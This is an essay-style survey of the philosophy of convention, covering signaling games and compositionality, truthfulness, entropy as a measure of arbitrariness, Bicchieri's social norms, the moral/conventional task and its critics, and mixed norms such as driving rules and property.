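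The sexton can send only a few messages, but English has unlimited sentences, so nobody could learn a separate convention for each. People understand new sentences because they know the words and the ways of combining them. Linguists call this property of language compositionality.

Some researchers have tried to produce compositional understanding in signaling games by letting senders combine signals. LaCroix argues that the usual models fail. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, illustrates the problem with a professor who wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender reports the garment and another reports the colour. After enough practice, the receiver always identifies the outfit correctly and seems to understand "red" and "dress".

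Then the second sender starts saying "rouge" instead of "red". A receiver who understood "dress" should still know that the professor is wearing a dress of some colour, and so keep one of the original two bits of information. But the receiver in the standard model has one urn for each *pair* of words, and it has never used the urn for "dress" and "rouge", so it gets no information and guesses among all four outfits. It had learned each of the four pairs as a single label, even though the senders were combining words systematically. LaCroix concludes that combining signals is not enough for compositional language, and that changing the learning rule alone will not help, because the game needs a different structure.

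Freeborn agrees about the standard models but shows that a fairly small change to the receiver is enough to produce compositional understanding. The receiver has an urn for each word, so a success with "red dress" adds a ball to both the "red" and "dress" urns. If the receiver just pooled the balls, it would choose the red dress only half the time, and the red suit and the blue dress a quarter of the time each. Freeborn therefore adds a rule that strongly favours the option with the most support. When "rouge" replaces "red", this receiver still understands "dress". So LaCroix's argument is a good one against models that store only whole messages, but it doesn't show that signaling games can never produce compositional understanding. Freeborn also notes that people readily learn the parts of artificial signals and recombine them.

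For human languages, this means the arbitrary choices are mostly in words and grammar. English speakers need conventions for words such as "dress" and for putting the colour first, but these conventions then determine what "red dress" means.

### Truthfulness and trust

Lewis's signaling games are also limited by their assumption that everyone agrees on the best act for each state. Someone who hears that it rained in Lisbon yesterday may not need to do anything. The usual response to a statement is to believe it, so in 1975 Lewis loosened his definition of convention to let conventions govern belief.

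In the same paper, "Languages and Language", he defined a language as a function that assigns to each sentence the circumstances in which it would be true. There are endlessly many such functions. English is one, and English with "left" and "right" swapped is another. According to Lewis, a population uses a particular language if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language, sustained by an interest in communication. People are truthful in a language if they try not to say things that are false in it, and trusting if they believe that what others say is true in it. Schwarz points out in *Language Use Without Trust* that Lewis's 1969 account required only truthfulness. Adding trust brings in the receiver's role in the signaling game.

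The account has trouble with sentences that nobody would normally use. Lewis admitted that if someone uttered a 300-word sentence, listeners would probably suspect a joke or a bet and would not trust it. Yet the sentence has a meaning, and the natural explanation is that its words already had meanings. This again suggests that the conventions belong to words more than to whole sentences.

The choice of language is arbitrary, but truthfulness isn't, because there is no alternative convention of general lying. Suppose everyone in Boston began to hang one lantern for sea and two for land, and everyone read them that way. Every signal would be false by the old code, but nobody would be deceived, because the townspeople would be truthful in the other code, the second perfect system in the table.

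A sexton who sees the troops leave by sea has two reasons to hang two lanterns. The first is that Revere takes two lanterns to mean "by sea", and this reason would disappear if Revere used the other code. The second is that people may be killed if Revere gets the route wrong. That is a reason to tell him the truth under any code, or in person if there were no code.

Several philosophers, including Wayne Davis and Bernard Williams, doubt that truthfulness sustains itself as a convention should. Hardly any driver wants a collision, but people often want to deceive, and they have an excellent opportunity to do so when everyone else is truthful and trusting.

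Huttegger and colleagues describe a game that shows what can follow. The state is "high" 40% of the time and "low" otherwise. The receiver wants to match the state, but the sender always does better if the receiver chooses high. With honest signals, the sender averages 0.88 and the receiver 1. A sender who always signals "high" to a trusting receiver gets 1, so honesty is not an equilibrium. Once receivers stop listening and always choose low, the sender gets 0.48 and the receiver 0.6, and both are worse off than they were with honest signals. (The temptation doesn't always win. In simulations of a small population with rare mutations, agents spent 57% of their time signaling perfectly.)

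This objection counts against Lewis's claim that an interest in communication is enough to keep people truthful. It doesn't affect the conventions about what words mean, since a liar depends on them as much as an honest speaker does. A sexton who wants Revere to guard the wrong route has to know Boston's code and use it. The newcomer from the other town hangs the same misleading lanterns, but he isn't lying. Telling him the code would solve the problem, but it wouldn't stop the lying sexton, who already knows it.

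## How arbitrary a convention is

Under Lewis's definition, a rule is either arbitrary or not, depending on whether an alternative could have been the convention instead. By this test, driving on the right and calling a fork a "fork" are equally arbitrary. But if Americans had to settle both from scratch, they would have about an even chance of driving on the right again and almost no chance of choosing the word "fork" again. O'Connor (2020), in *Measuring Conventionality*, uses these examples to argue that conventions come in degrees of arbitrariness.

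Options can also differ in how good they are. In the game below, two people do well by making the same choice, but matching on B has a payoff of *x* instead of 1.

| | Other person chooses A | Other person chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **One person chooses A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **One person chooses B** | 0, 0 | *x*, *x* |

If *x* is 1, this is the driving game. If *x* is 100, both ways of matching are still coordination equilibria, but a group that settled on B would probably have done so because B was far better, not by chance. Lewis held that people could not come to rely on one another to follow a badly deficient alternative. On his view, A would not be a possible convention, and B would not be a convention either because it would have no alternative. That may be right when *x* is 100, but *x* could also be 2, 5 or 20, and it is hard to say at which value B would stop being a convention.

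Lewis allowed for degrees of convention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but these degrees measured how fully a population satisfied the clauses of his definition. A rule that everyone follows could be fully conventional in that sense whether it had one alternative or a thousand.

### Quality, likelihood and stability

In *Natural Conventions and Indirect Speech Acts*, Simons and Zollman (2019) keep Lewis's definition but argue that some of the conventions it covers are more "natural" than others. A convention is more natural if it benefits people more, is more likely to arise, or is harder to dislodge once people follow it.

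To see how these are related, suppose that people in a large population meet in random pairs, play the game above, and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Let *q* be the share who choose A. Someone who chooses A gets 1 whenever they meet another A-chooser, so they average *q*. Someone who chooses B averages *x*(1 − *q*). A spreads if *q* > *x*(1 − *q*), that is, if *q* > *x*/(1 + *x*). So everyone ends up choosing A from a fraction 1/(1 + *x*) of possible starting points, and B from the rest. Game theorists call the set of starting points that lead to an outcome its basin of attraction.

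When *x* is 1, each basin covers half the starting points. When *x* is 50, A's basin covers 1/51 of them, or about 2%, so B is much more likely to arise. B is also more stable. In a town of 100 people who all choose A, two people switching to B are enough to start a general move to B, because B-choosers then average a payoff of 1 and A-choosers 0.98. If everyone chose B, 99 people would have to switch before A could take over.

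In this game, the better convention is also more likely to arise and more stable, but that isn't true of every game. In the stag hunt, a hunter who goes after stag gets 2*q* on average, where *q* is the share of hunters going after stag, and a hunter who goes after hares always gets 1. Stag hunting spreads if more than half the hunters already do it, so the two conventions have basins of attraction of the same size. Each hunter gets twice as much when everyone hunts stag as when everyone hunts hares, but under these assumptions stag hunting is no more likely to arise and no more stable.

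A convention can also be more likely than its alternatives without being better. Gasparri (2023), in *Inherent and probabilistic naturalness*, describes an example that Simons and Zollman take from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two strangers have to meet in New York tomorrow and cannot communicate. Asked where and when they would go, a surprising number of people answer Grand Central Station at noon. Any other place and time would work just as well if both strangers chose it, but Grand Central at noon is a focal point, an option that people pick without communicating because it stands out to all of them.

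### Arbitrariness in bits

O'Connor concentrates on how likely each convention is to arise, which seems the closest of the three to the idea that a rule could have been otherwise. The proposal is that a choice is more arbitrary the harder it is to predict how it will come out. Information theory already has a measure of this, called entropy:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability of an outcome, which O'Connor takes from the size of its basin, and Σ adds up the terms for all the outcomes. −log₂ *p* measures how surprising an outcome is. An outcome that is certain scores 0 bits, one with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit. H is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

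For the game above, the formula gives these results:

| *x* (payoff for matching on B) | Starting points that lead to A | H, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.92 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.44 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.14 |

Making B twice as good as A barely lowers the score. Even when B is ten times as good, the choice is nearly half as arbitrary as which side of the road to drive on.

More options raise the score. If there were 1,024 equally likely words for a fork, each would have a surprise of log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. The choice of a word would then score 10 bits, compared with 1 for the side of the road. The real score for "fork" is unknown. Long words are probably less likely than short ones, and many languages use a "ma" sound for mothers because infants can make it early. O'Connor thinks listing all the possible words with their probabilities would be neither practical nor useful.

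H is the average surprise over the two outcomes, A and B, but the surprise of each outcome can be very different from that average. When *x* is 50, the surprise is only 0.03 bits if a population ends up at B and 5.67 bits if it ends up at A.

H is zero only when one outcome is certain, and it has no upper limit. O'Connor concludes that almost everything people do in common is at least slightly conventional, so sorting practices into conventions and non-conventions makes little sense.

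### Asking for the salt

Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" is literally asking about the listener's abilities, but nearly everyone hears a request. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a convention. The listener can work out what the speaker wants without a convention, because people at dinner rarely want to know whether someone is able to pass the salt. But "Do you have the capacity to pass me the salt?" has much the same literal meaning, and people don't use it to ask for salt.

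Simons and Zollman treat indirect requests as a highly natural convention. In their game, a group either uses them or doesn't. If two people follow different practices, one may ask "Can you pass the salt?" and the other may answer "yes" without moving. Groups that use indirect requests do better than groups that don't, because such requests are polite. When people with different practices meet, those who use indirect requests also cope better. Groups are therefore more likely to end up using them, and O'Connor calculates an entropy of 0.88 bits, about the same as for two outcomes with chances of 70% and 30%.

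On this model, the practice is both conventional and useful. The figure of 0.88 depends on payoffs that Simons and Zollman chose to illustrate the situation, so it is not a finding about English. A larger reward for politeness would have produced a lower number.

The probabilities can also come from a survey of what societies do. Languages can arrange subject, verb and object in six orders, which would score 2.59 bits if all six were equally common. In a sample of 402 languages, 45% use subject-object-verb, 42% use subject-verb-object, as English does, and 9% use verb-subject-object. Two more orders make up the rest, and no language in the sample uses the sixth, object-subject-verb. O'Connor calculates 1.57 bits from these figures, about the same as for three equally common orders. Something evidently favours a few of the orders, and one theory is that they spread information more evenly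 through the sentence. But related languages may also share an order because they inherited it, and the 1.57 bits do not separate the two explanations.

### The choice of model

O'Connor grants that the score depends on how a researcher represents the situation. In one of the paper's examples, two friends meet every week to watch one of their two favourite films. If each film is equally likely, the choice scores 1 bit. But the friends might occasionally skip the film and talk. If the researcher assigns talking a 2% chance and each film 49%, the score rises to 1.12 bits, although the friends behave exactly as before. A researcher could keep adding unlikely options and raise the score each time.

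How much history to include matters more. The calculation from basins treats every starting point as equally likely, which gives the driving rule a score of 1 bit, as arbitrary as a coin toss. But if three quarters of the drivers in a new country moved there from places that drive on the right, the copying model makes it certain that the country will end up driving on the right. Including where the drivers came from therefore lowers the score to 0, which means the rule is not arbitrary at all.

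Researchers also have to decide what to count. Languages have between two and eleven basic colour terms, and O'Connor finds that the number of terms across 98 languages scores 3.01 bits, out of a possible 3.32. "Universalists", who believe that the way people see colour strongly shapes colour vocabularies, can accept this much variation because they think languages acquire colour terms in stages. Their main claim is about where the categories lie in the range of visible colours, which the number of terms does not measure.

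O'Connor replies that the model should fit the question. A model of what usefulness alone would produce can leave out history, but a model of a particular group of societies should include their circumstances. It can also help to compare the two, for example by checking whether real word orders vary less than a model of efficient communication predicts.

This is a reasonable answer, but it limits how the numbers can be used. They are informative when a single model produces all of them, as in the table for different values of *x*. The values of 1.57 for word order and 0.88 for indirect requests are little evidence that word order is more arbitrary, because one comes from a survey and the other from invented payoffs. The comparison between "fork" and the side of the road is safer, because any sensible model would allow far more words than sides.

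### Reasons to follow the rule now

A rule that scores high for arbitrariness can still be important, and one that scores low can still be bad. Gasparri objects that Simons and Zollman put two different kinds of property on one list. How well a rule works and how firmly it holds are properties of the rule itself, but how likely it is to catch on is a property of the event of people adopting it. How well a rule works can explain why it was likely to catch on, but not the reverse.

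The two can even point in opposite directions. Most words give no clue to their meaning, which makes them harder to learn than words like "buzz". But human speech has a limited stock of sounds, and a language that relied on resemblance could not express nearly enough. Gasparri concludes that vocabularies full of such words were very likely to arise despite being hard on learners. (Linguists often call these words "arbitrary" too, but they mean that the sound doesn't reveal the meaning. The two senses can come apart, as Gasparri, Filippi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Notions of arbitrariness*. The American Sign Language sign for a house looks like a house, yet signers learn it from one another.)

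Entropy measures how easily a rule could have been different, not whether anyone has reason to follow it today. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, the choice of side remained just as arbitrary, but each driver now had reason to keep right instead of left.

The score also doesn't measure how serious it is to break a convention. Driving on the wrong side of the road breaks a convention that scores only 1 bit, while calling a fork a "prong" breaks one that might score 10.

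A score of zero doesn't give people a reason to follow a convention either. O'Connor applies the measure to a survey by the anthropologists George Murdock and Caterina Provost of how 185 cultures divided work between men and women. Making leather goods scores 0.99 bits, because men did it about as often as women. Hunting large aquatic animals scores 0, because only men did it. That regularity probably has causes, such as differences in strength, but it doesn't give a woman who is able to hunt these animals and wants to a reason not to.

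The scale also does not separate conventions from norms backed by reasons, because both can score low. When *x* is 50, the choice between A and B scores only 0.14 bits, and nearly every population ends up at B. But someone who chose B among people who all chose A would get nothing, so the reason to choose B still depends entirely on what others do. The rule against hitting pedestrians would presumably score close to zero as well, but the reasons for it do not depend on what others do.

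## Norms backed by reasons that hold whatever others do

A reason is *practice-dependent* if it exists only because other people follow the rule, like a Boston driver's reason to keep right. It is *practice-independent* if it would exist anyway, like the reason to brake for a child. A norm needs a practice-independent reason to count as reason-backed, but it doesn't matter how many people accept the norm or how harshly they punish those who break it. Nor does anyone have to recognise the reason. Even if a whole country thought it acceptable to run people over, doing so would still injure them.

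### What people take to justify a rule

Oxford dons pass the port to the left after dinner, and part of the reason is that this is what dons do. Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, contrast this custom with the Canadian norm against murdering one's parents. Canadians think such murders are wrong, but not because Canadians generally refrain from them. On this account, the judgments behind social norms rest at least partly on a practice that people presume to exist, whereas moral judgments do not.

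People can accept a norm while being wrong about whether others follow it. In an invented example, Moldovans agree that nobody should urinate in public swimming pools, and they justify this partly by saying that people there don't do it. Most of them do, secretly and with some embarrassment. Southwood and Eriksson hold that the norm still exists, because people accept the rule and disapprove of anyone they catch. A convention could not exist under these conditions, since it is a regularity in what people actually do.

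A convention can also exist without a norm. Some friends have lunch at Imelda's Inn every Friday at noon, and each goes because the others will be there. Another inn or time would have suited them as well. Their parents were so moralistic that they now loathe obligations, and they would stop enjoying the lunches if anyone felt bound to come. When one stays away, the others do not think he has done anything wrong. The example is far-fetched, but it refutes Lewis's claim that a convention is by definition a socially enforced norm.

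Southwood, in *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, calls this account the Grounds View and defends it against two rivals. According to the Form View, moral judgments have a special logical form, such as applying to everyone without conditions. According to the Content View, they have a special subject, such as respect for persons. Edmundson, in a 2012 review for Jotwell, explains the main objection to the Content View, which is that two people can make the same judgment on different grounds. Suppose one employer thinks beating servants is wrong because it hurts them, and another thinks so only because it isn't done in good households. The content is the same, but on the Grounds View only the first employer has made a moral judgment.

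Edmundson also raises a difficulty for the Grounds View. A don might defend passing the port to the left by appealing only to some general value that the custom serves, without treating the custom itself as a reason, and the don's judgment would still seem to be about a convention. Southwood replies that this defence leaves out the dons' attachment to the practice as their own. That may be true of port, but it is less true of traffic, since a visitor from Singapore has every reason to keep right in Boston without feeling any attachment to American driving.

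The Grounds View classifies judgments by what a person takes to justify them, which may differ from the reasons the person actually has. Suppose a college gives up its custom of passing the port to the left while one of its dons is abroad. The don returns, unaware of the change, and still judges that the port must go to the left because that is the custom.

### If no one followed the rule

One can find out which kind of reason supports a rule by asking whether the reason to follow it would remain if no one else did. Lewis imagined a similar case, in which everyone else drives on the left while the police still enforce driving on the right.

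The norm against assault is the clearest example. If everyone in a town hit people who annoyed them, a punch would hurt as much as it does now. The townspeople might more often have reason to hit back in self-defense, but the reason not to hurt people would remain.

Queueing is a harder case because only some of the reasons behind it depend on other people queueing. If nobody at a bus stop queues, there is no reason to stand where the line would have ended, and anyone who does may miss the bus. But there is still a reason not to shove an old man aside, and perhaps a reason to let someone who has waited an hour get on first.

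Table manners also include both arbitrary conventions and norms with independent reasons behind them. Nobody would have a reason to keep their fork in their left hand if no one else did, but spitting into the shared soup would spread colds even if everyone did it.

Southwood and Eriksson argue that people accept a conditional rule about taxes, to pay if and only if others generally pay. One person's payment won't keep a hospital open if nobody else pays, so the reason to pay seems to disappear. But nobody breaks the conditional rule when everyone stops paying, and people can go on accepting it. Southwood makes a similar allowance for moral judgments. A practice may merely "activate the conditions", in a phrase that Edmundson quotes, under which a moral principle applies. The principle behind paying taxes might be that people should do their share in a scheme they benefit from, which could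 be sound even in a place with no such scheme.

But the same argument applies to driving. "Keep to whichever side the others keep to" is good advice in every country, and it protects people from injury. If that made keeping right a reason-backed norm, hardly any rule would be a convention. The test therefore has to be applied to each specific rule separately. The reason to keep right disappears if nobody else does, while the reason not to endanger people remains whatever others do. Many ordinary rules are mixed norms, arbitrary rules that serve a reason independent of the practice. Monti (2023), in *Are There Any Conventional Obligations?*, sets out an argument that any obligation to follow a convention must derive from an obligation that doesn't depend on that convention.

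A rule can also fail the test without being a convention, because a convention needs both a reason that depends on what others do and an alternative that would have served as well. If every factory on a river dumps its waste there, the fish may already be dead, and one more barrel may do no further harm. A factory owner then has less reason, or none, to hold back. But the rule against dumping was not arbitrary, because no alternative rule would have protected the fish equally well.

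### Social norms and the prisoner's dilemma

A citizen whose neighbours all pay their taxes can still gain by not paying, but a driver who alone breaks a traffic rule is likely to crash. Game theorists study the citizen's temptation with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game about two suspects. Lewis used the game to show that not every equilibrium is a convention.

The same game can describe two neighbours who share a drainage ditch. Whoever works on clearing it loses 3 through the effort, and each person's work gives each of them 2. If both work, each gets 4 − 3 = 1. If only one works, that person gets 2 − 3 = −1 and the other gets 2. The table gives A's payoff first.

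| | B works | B shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **A works** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A shirks** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B works, A gets 2 by shirking and 1 by working. If B shirks, A gets 0 by shirking and −1 by working. Shirking is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to shirk, which gives them 0 each, although they would get 1 each if both worked. Unlike the drivers, who only needed to settle on one of two good equilibria, A and B have no good equilibrium available.

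Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, argues that social norms solve problems like this one, in which people's interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. People follow a social norm only if they expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe that others expect them to follow it too (a normative expectation). When both conditions hold, people prefer to conform even if doing so leaves them somewhat worse off.

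Bicchieri says that a social norm turns the original game into a coordination game. Suppose each neighbour would rather not take advantage of someone who is doing their share, and so values shirking at 2 less when the other works. Shirking is then worth 0 if the other works, compared with 1 for working. If the other shirks, shirking still gives 0 and working −1. The game now has two equilibria, both working and both shirking, and each neighbour's best choice depends on what the other will do, as in the stag hunt. If either stops expecting the other to work, both go back to the original game and shirk.

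Social norms therefore fall between conventions and moral rules. People follow a social norm, like a convention, on condition that others do. But following a social norm often goes against a person's interests, which is not usually true of a convention. Bicchieri holds that moral rules, unlike social norms, do not necessarily depend on expectations about others.

People can differ in whether their reasons for following a norm depend on what others do. Bicchieri imagines asking someone who normally tells the truth whether he would still do so in a world where people systematically lie. He might answer that it would be stupid to, since it would put him at a disadvantage. His preference for honesty then depends on other people's honesty, even if he had never thought about it. Another person might say that they would stay honest regardless. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and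 Sontuoso similarly distinguish social norms, which belong to particular groups and contexts, from a person's stable commitment to a principle.

Southwood and Eriksson reject Bicchieri's view that a norm exists only if people prefer to conform to it. In another of their examples, Australians accept that nobody should go completely naked on the beach, but every one of them would secretly prefer to, even while the others stay dressed. Southwood and Eriksson say that the rule against nudity is still a norm. The two accounts serve different purposes. Bicchieri wants to predict when people will comply, so their preferences matter. The rule against nudity counts as a norm if a norm is a standard by which people judge conduct.

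Bicchieri's conditions also concern people's motives, which can disappear while a reason remains. If B shirks, A probably won't want to clear the ditch, but A's work would still be worth 2 to B. That is a reason to do it, though perhaps not a strong enough one given the effort. By contrast, a driver who keeps right when everyone else keeps left benefits nobody.

### Turiel's moral/conventional task

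Philosophers can sort norms by their reasons, but psychologists have disputed whether ordinary people do. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg thought that young children do not. On Kohlberg's account, children up to about the age of six think of wrong behaviour simply as behaviour that gets punished. Elliot Turiel, a student of Kohlberg's, disagreed, and in the 1970s he began experiments to show that children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones from an early age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the method and the long dispute that followed.

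In the moral/conventional task, a researcher tells a child a short story in which somebody breaks a rule. One child pushes another off a swing, for example, or comes to school in pyjamas. The researcher then asks three main questions:

1. Is it wrong, and if so, how serious is it?
2. Would it still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it?
3. Would it be wrong in another school or another country, or at another time?

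Researchers usually also ask why the act is wrong, and look for answers about harm, injustice or rights in moral cases and about custom, order or punishment in conventional ones.

The early results were much as Turiel had predicted. Children said that hitting, stealing and breaking other people's things were wrong everywhere and would be wrong even if the teacher allowed them, and the reason they usually gave was that somebody got hurt. They thought that chewing gum in class or calling the teacher by her first name was less serious, and that either would be all right if the teacher allowed it or the school had different rules. Most children made these distinctions by age four. *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (Kelly and Stich, 2008) counts more than 60 papers in this tradition, with participants of many nationalities and religions.

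Some of the strongest evidence comes from Larry Nucci and Turiel, who asked religious children and teenagers whether the authorities could change the rules. *Mistakes to Avoid in Attacking the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Rosas, 2012) reports that more than 90% of the Catholics said it would be wrong for religious authorities to remove rules against acts such as stealing and hurting people. Only 40% said the same about the Pope removing rules on religious or sexual behaviour. About 90% of the Orthodox Jews and fundamentalist Christians thought it would be wrong even for God to change the moral rules, though God could change the rules of worship.

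The psychologist James Blair reported in 1995 that psychopathic prisoners did not distinguish the two kinds of rule, and several philosophers concluded that psychopaths do not really understand morality. But Blair had tested only ten psychopaths and ten other prisoners. When Aharoni and colleagues gave a modified version of the task to 109 offenders in 2012, the offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they performed.

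Richard Shweder and colleagues questioned whether harm is what makes people treat a rule as moral. They interviewed Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, who thought it a serious moral wrong for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, though this seems to hurt nobody. Turiel and colleagues answered that the Hindus believed the father's soul would not receive salvation if his son ate chicken, and so thought the act did great harm. On this reading, the Hindus and the Americans Shweder also interviewed agreed that harm is wrong but disagreed about which acts cause it.

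Jonathan Haidt therefore made up stories in which harm was hard to find, including one about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it, and asked people whether anyone was hurt. Many people, especially poorer people in both Brazil and the United States, still condemned the acts as morally wrong. One of the two questions Haidt used to classify the answers was whether the person should be stopped or punished, and Turiel's supporters can object that people punish breaches of convention too. But Berniūnas and colleagues later used questions much closer to Turiel's and also found that people gave moral answers about acts they themselves called harmless, such as using the national flag to clean a toilet.

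Researchers have had a similar dispute over table manners. Shaun Nichols asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it, and they tended to say this would be wrong even if the host allowed it. Nichols concluded that strong emotions such as disgust, and not just harm, make people treat a rule as moral. When Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment, 71% of participants said the spitting had affected the other guests badly, and those people were more likely to say the host's permission made no difference. So concern for the other guests explains at least some of the judgments that seemed to come from disgust.

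### Whipping, spanking and slavery

These critics all looked for harmless acts that people treat as moral wrongs. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), Kelly, Stich and colleagues instead looked for harmful acts that people excuse when an authority allows them or when they happened long ago. Nearly all the harmful acts in earlier studies were things that children do to one another, such as pulling hair. Blair used such examples even when studying murderers.

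Kelly and colleagues recruited 1,635 adults online. Each read one of nine pairs of stories, in one of two orders. After each story, they said whether the act was OK and rated it from 0 ("not at all bad") to 9 ("very bad"). In one pair, a teacher spanks a disruptive boy who keeps hitting other children. The law and her principal forbid spanking in one version and allow it in the other. Six of the nine pairs varied permission in this way, and the table shows how many people said the act was OK.

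| Act | OK when allowed | OK when forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing commandos in interrogation training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting at school | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair at school | 14% | 4% |

Two more pairs varied the time or place. Many more participants accepted an officer whipping a drunken sailor when the scenario was set 300 years ago than when it was set in 2004. For slavery, 11% accepted it in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% in the American South, a small but statistically significant difference. The last pair was about eating parts of dead relatives at funerals, which 74% accepted in foreign cultures and 56% in Northern California. This pair tested Nichols's theory, under which strong disgust should have led people to condemn the practice everywhere.

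The results are a serious problem for the claim that people treat harmful acts as wrong whatever the authorities say, but they don't show that people generally defer to authority. In three of the six rows, more than three quarters of participants rejected the act even when it was allowed. The figure for hitting is harder to dismiss, because hitting was one of the standard examples in the earlier research. Kelly and colleagues had suspected that the earlier results looked too consistent because they relied on childish examples, but hitting is a childish example and it counted against the claim as strongly as most of the adult ones.

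Part of the gap may come from disobedience. A sergeant who abuses trainees against orders is hurting people and also defying the Pentagon. Someone who thinks rough training is justified could still say this sergeant did wrong, without changing their mind about the harm.

### Replies to Kelly and colleagues

Ben Fraser replied in 2012 that the stories differed in more than time and permission. Three hundred years ago, whipping may have been the only punishment harsh enough to keep a lookout sober, and the lives of everyone aboard could depend on him. People who accept whipping then but not now might be applying the same moral principle in both cases, that harm is permissible when it is necessary for a sufficiently valuable end. Fraser also suggested that participants might trust the military to know whether harsh training works, in which case permission would be evidence that the harm is necessary.

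Quintelier and Fessler (2015), in *Confounds in Moral/Conventional Studies*, answer with an experiment they had run with De Smet. Both versions of their story have the same time and place, a ship with an American crew in international waters in 2010. In one version, everyone aboard thinks whipping is an appropriate punishment and nobody accepts withholding food. In the other, the usual punishment is withholding food, and whipping goes against custom. Participants were more likely to accept whipping where it was the custom. The effect was stronger when the story spelled out more aspects of the custom, and participants' reasons didn't point to the kind of principle Fraser had proposed.

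This is better evidence than the original story about whipping, but one difference remains. If everyone aboard thinks whipping is appropriate, the drunken sailor presumably does too. Participants may have thought it less wrong to whip a man who accepted the punishment. The custom would then have changed a morally relevant fact, just as other people's tax payments create a scheme to which each person should contribute their share.

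Quintelier and Fessler also argue that the classic studies are flawed in the opposite direction. When a researcher asks a child to imagine a school with no rule against hitting, the child probably still imagines teachers and pupils who object to it, so the custom remains even though the rule is gone. By contrast, if a school drops its rule against pyjamas, little else stops pupils from wearing them. A fair comparison would remove every trace of the custom in both cases. This is a good criticism, and it also shows that the question about the teacher is a weaker version of the counterfactual test, which supposes that no one follows the rule at all.

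Rosas offers two explanations that together cover seven of the nine pairs. The first is that when an authority permits something harmful, people feel that two rules apply, one against the harm and one that gives the authority a say. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, many participants gave what they believed were electric shocks to an innocent person because a scientist told them to. Few would infer that the participants saw nothing wrong with hurting people. Someone who says that hitting is "OK" at a school that allows it may mean only that it doesn't break the school's rules. Rosas suggests asking separately whether the act breaks the authority's rule and whether it is wrong in any other way.

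The other explanation is that four of the pairs involve punishment. The sailor was drunk on watch, and the boy had been hitting other children. People might think authorities have the right to decide on corporal punishment without thinking they could make it acceptable to hurt the innocent. Rosas admits this idea needs testing and leaves the results on slavery unexplained.

Victor Kumar accepts the exceptions but thinks the distinction can survive them. He treats moral judgment as a natural kind, like gold or water. Scientists identify a natural kind by finding a cluster of properties that regularly go together, and such a cluster can have exceptions. If people who judge an act wrong everywhere usually also judge it wrong regardless of authority, a few stories in which they make one judgment without the other would not refute the theory. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on how common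 the exceptions are. Nobody knows, because researchers chose the stories themselves and never drew them from a representative sample of the things people condemn.

Later experiments have not settled the matter. A 2015 study by Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, whose examples included wife beating and rape, found that people judged harmful acts less bad when they happened long ago or far away. In 2014, Royzman and colleagues suggested that some people struggle with the hypothetical questions. In their experiment, people who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everybody had agreed to allow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the success of Kumar's kind of defence as an open question.

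### Kinds of reason and kinds of judgment

The experiments are evidence about whether people's judgments sort norms neatly into two classes, not about whether there are two kinds of reason. Kelly and colleagues found that 52% of adults accepted hitting at school when the teacher allowed it. But the teacher's permission doesn't make the blow hurt any less, so the reason against hitting remains even if half the participants gave it little weight.

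Even a perfect result for Turiel, with every child in the world saying that hitting was wrong regardless of the rules, would have shown only what children think. It would not have proved that there are practice-independent reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that researchers sometimes write as if showing that a judgment is a moral one also showed that it is true.

Kelly and Stich favour a theory on which the mind uses a single system for moral and conventional rules. The system picks up whatever rules the community enforces with punishment, stores them together, and makes people want to follow them and punish those who don't. Each stored rule can specify whom it applies to and how serious a violation is, which would explain why people's answers vary so much from one rule to another. If the theory is right, a child may learn "don't hit" and "don't wear pyjamas to school"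 in the same way and feel much the same about breaking them. The two rules would still have different reasons behind them, and a child who moved to a school where everyone wore pyjamas would have no reason to keep following the pyjama rule.

For the same reason, people's answers to Turiel's questions are not a reliable standard for judging a language model's answers. If a teacher allowed hitting, a model that matched the adults in the 2007 study would approve of it about half the time. A developer could not tell from this match whether the model had also learned that hitting hurts the victim even when a teacher allows it.

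## Why breaking an arbitrary rule can still be wrong

A driver who keeps left in Boston breaks a rule that could just as well have been the opposite, and may kill someone. The driver had a reason not to endanger people even before anyone agreed which side to drive on. Once everyone else keeps right, keeping right is the only safe way to drive, so that reason now supports the arbitrary rule, which makes it a mixed norm. Property, promises and gestures of respect work in much the same way.

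| Norm | Practice-independent reason | Arbitrary part | Wrong done by breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on the right | People should not endanger others | Right rather than left | Putting other people at risk of a crash |
| Property | People need to be able to count on having things, and fights over them do harm | What makes someone the owner | Taking what another person was counting on |
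| Promising | People should not mislead those who rely on them | Which words or acts make a promise | Letting down someone who relied on it |
| Gestures of respect | People should treat one another with respect | Which gesture shows it | Insulting people, or showing that their feelings don't matter |

In one fishing village, a boat found adrift might belong to whoever finds it, and in the next village to whoever lost it. Under either rule, people would know who owns the boat, but keeping it is fair in the first village and theft in the second. Pushing the owner overboard would be wrong in both villages, even without a custom against it.

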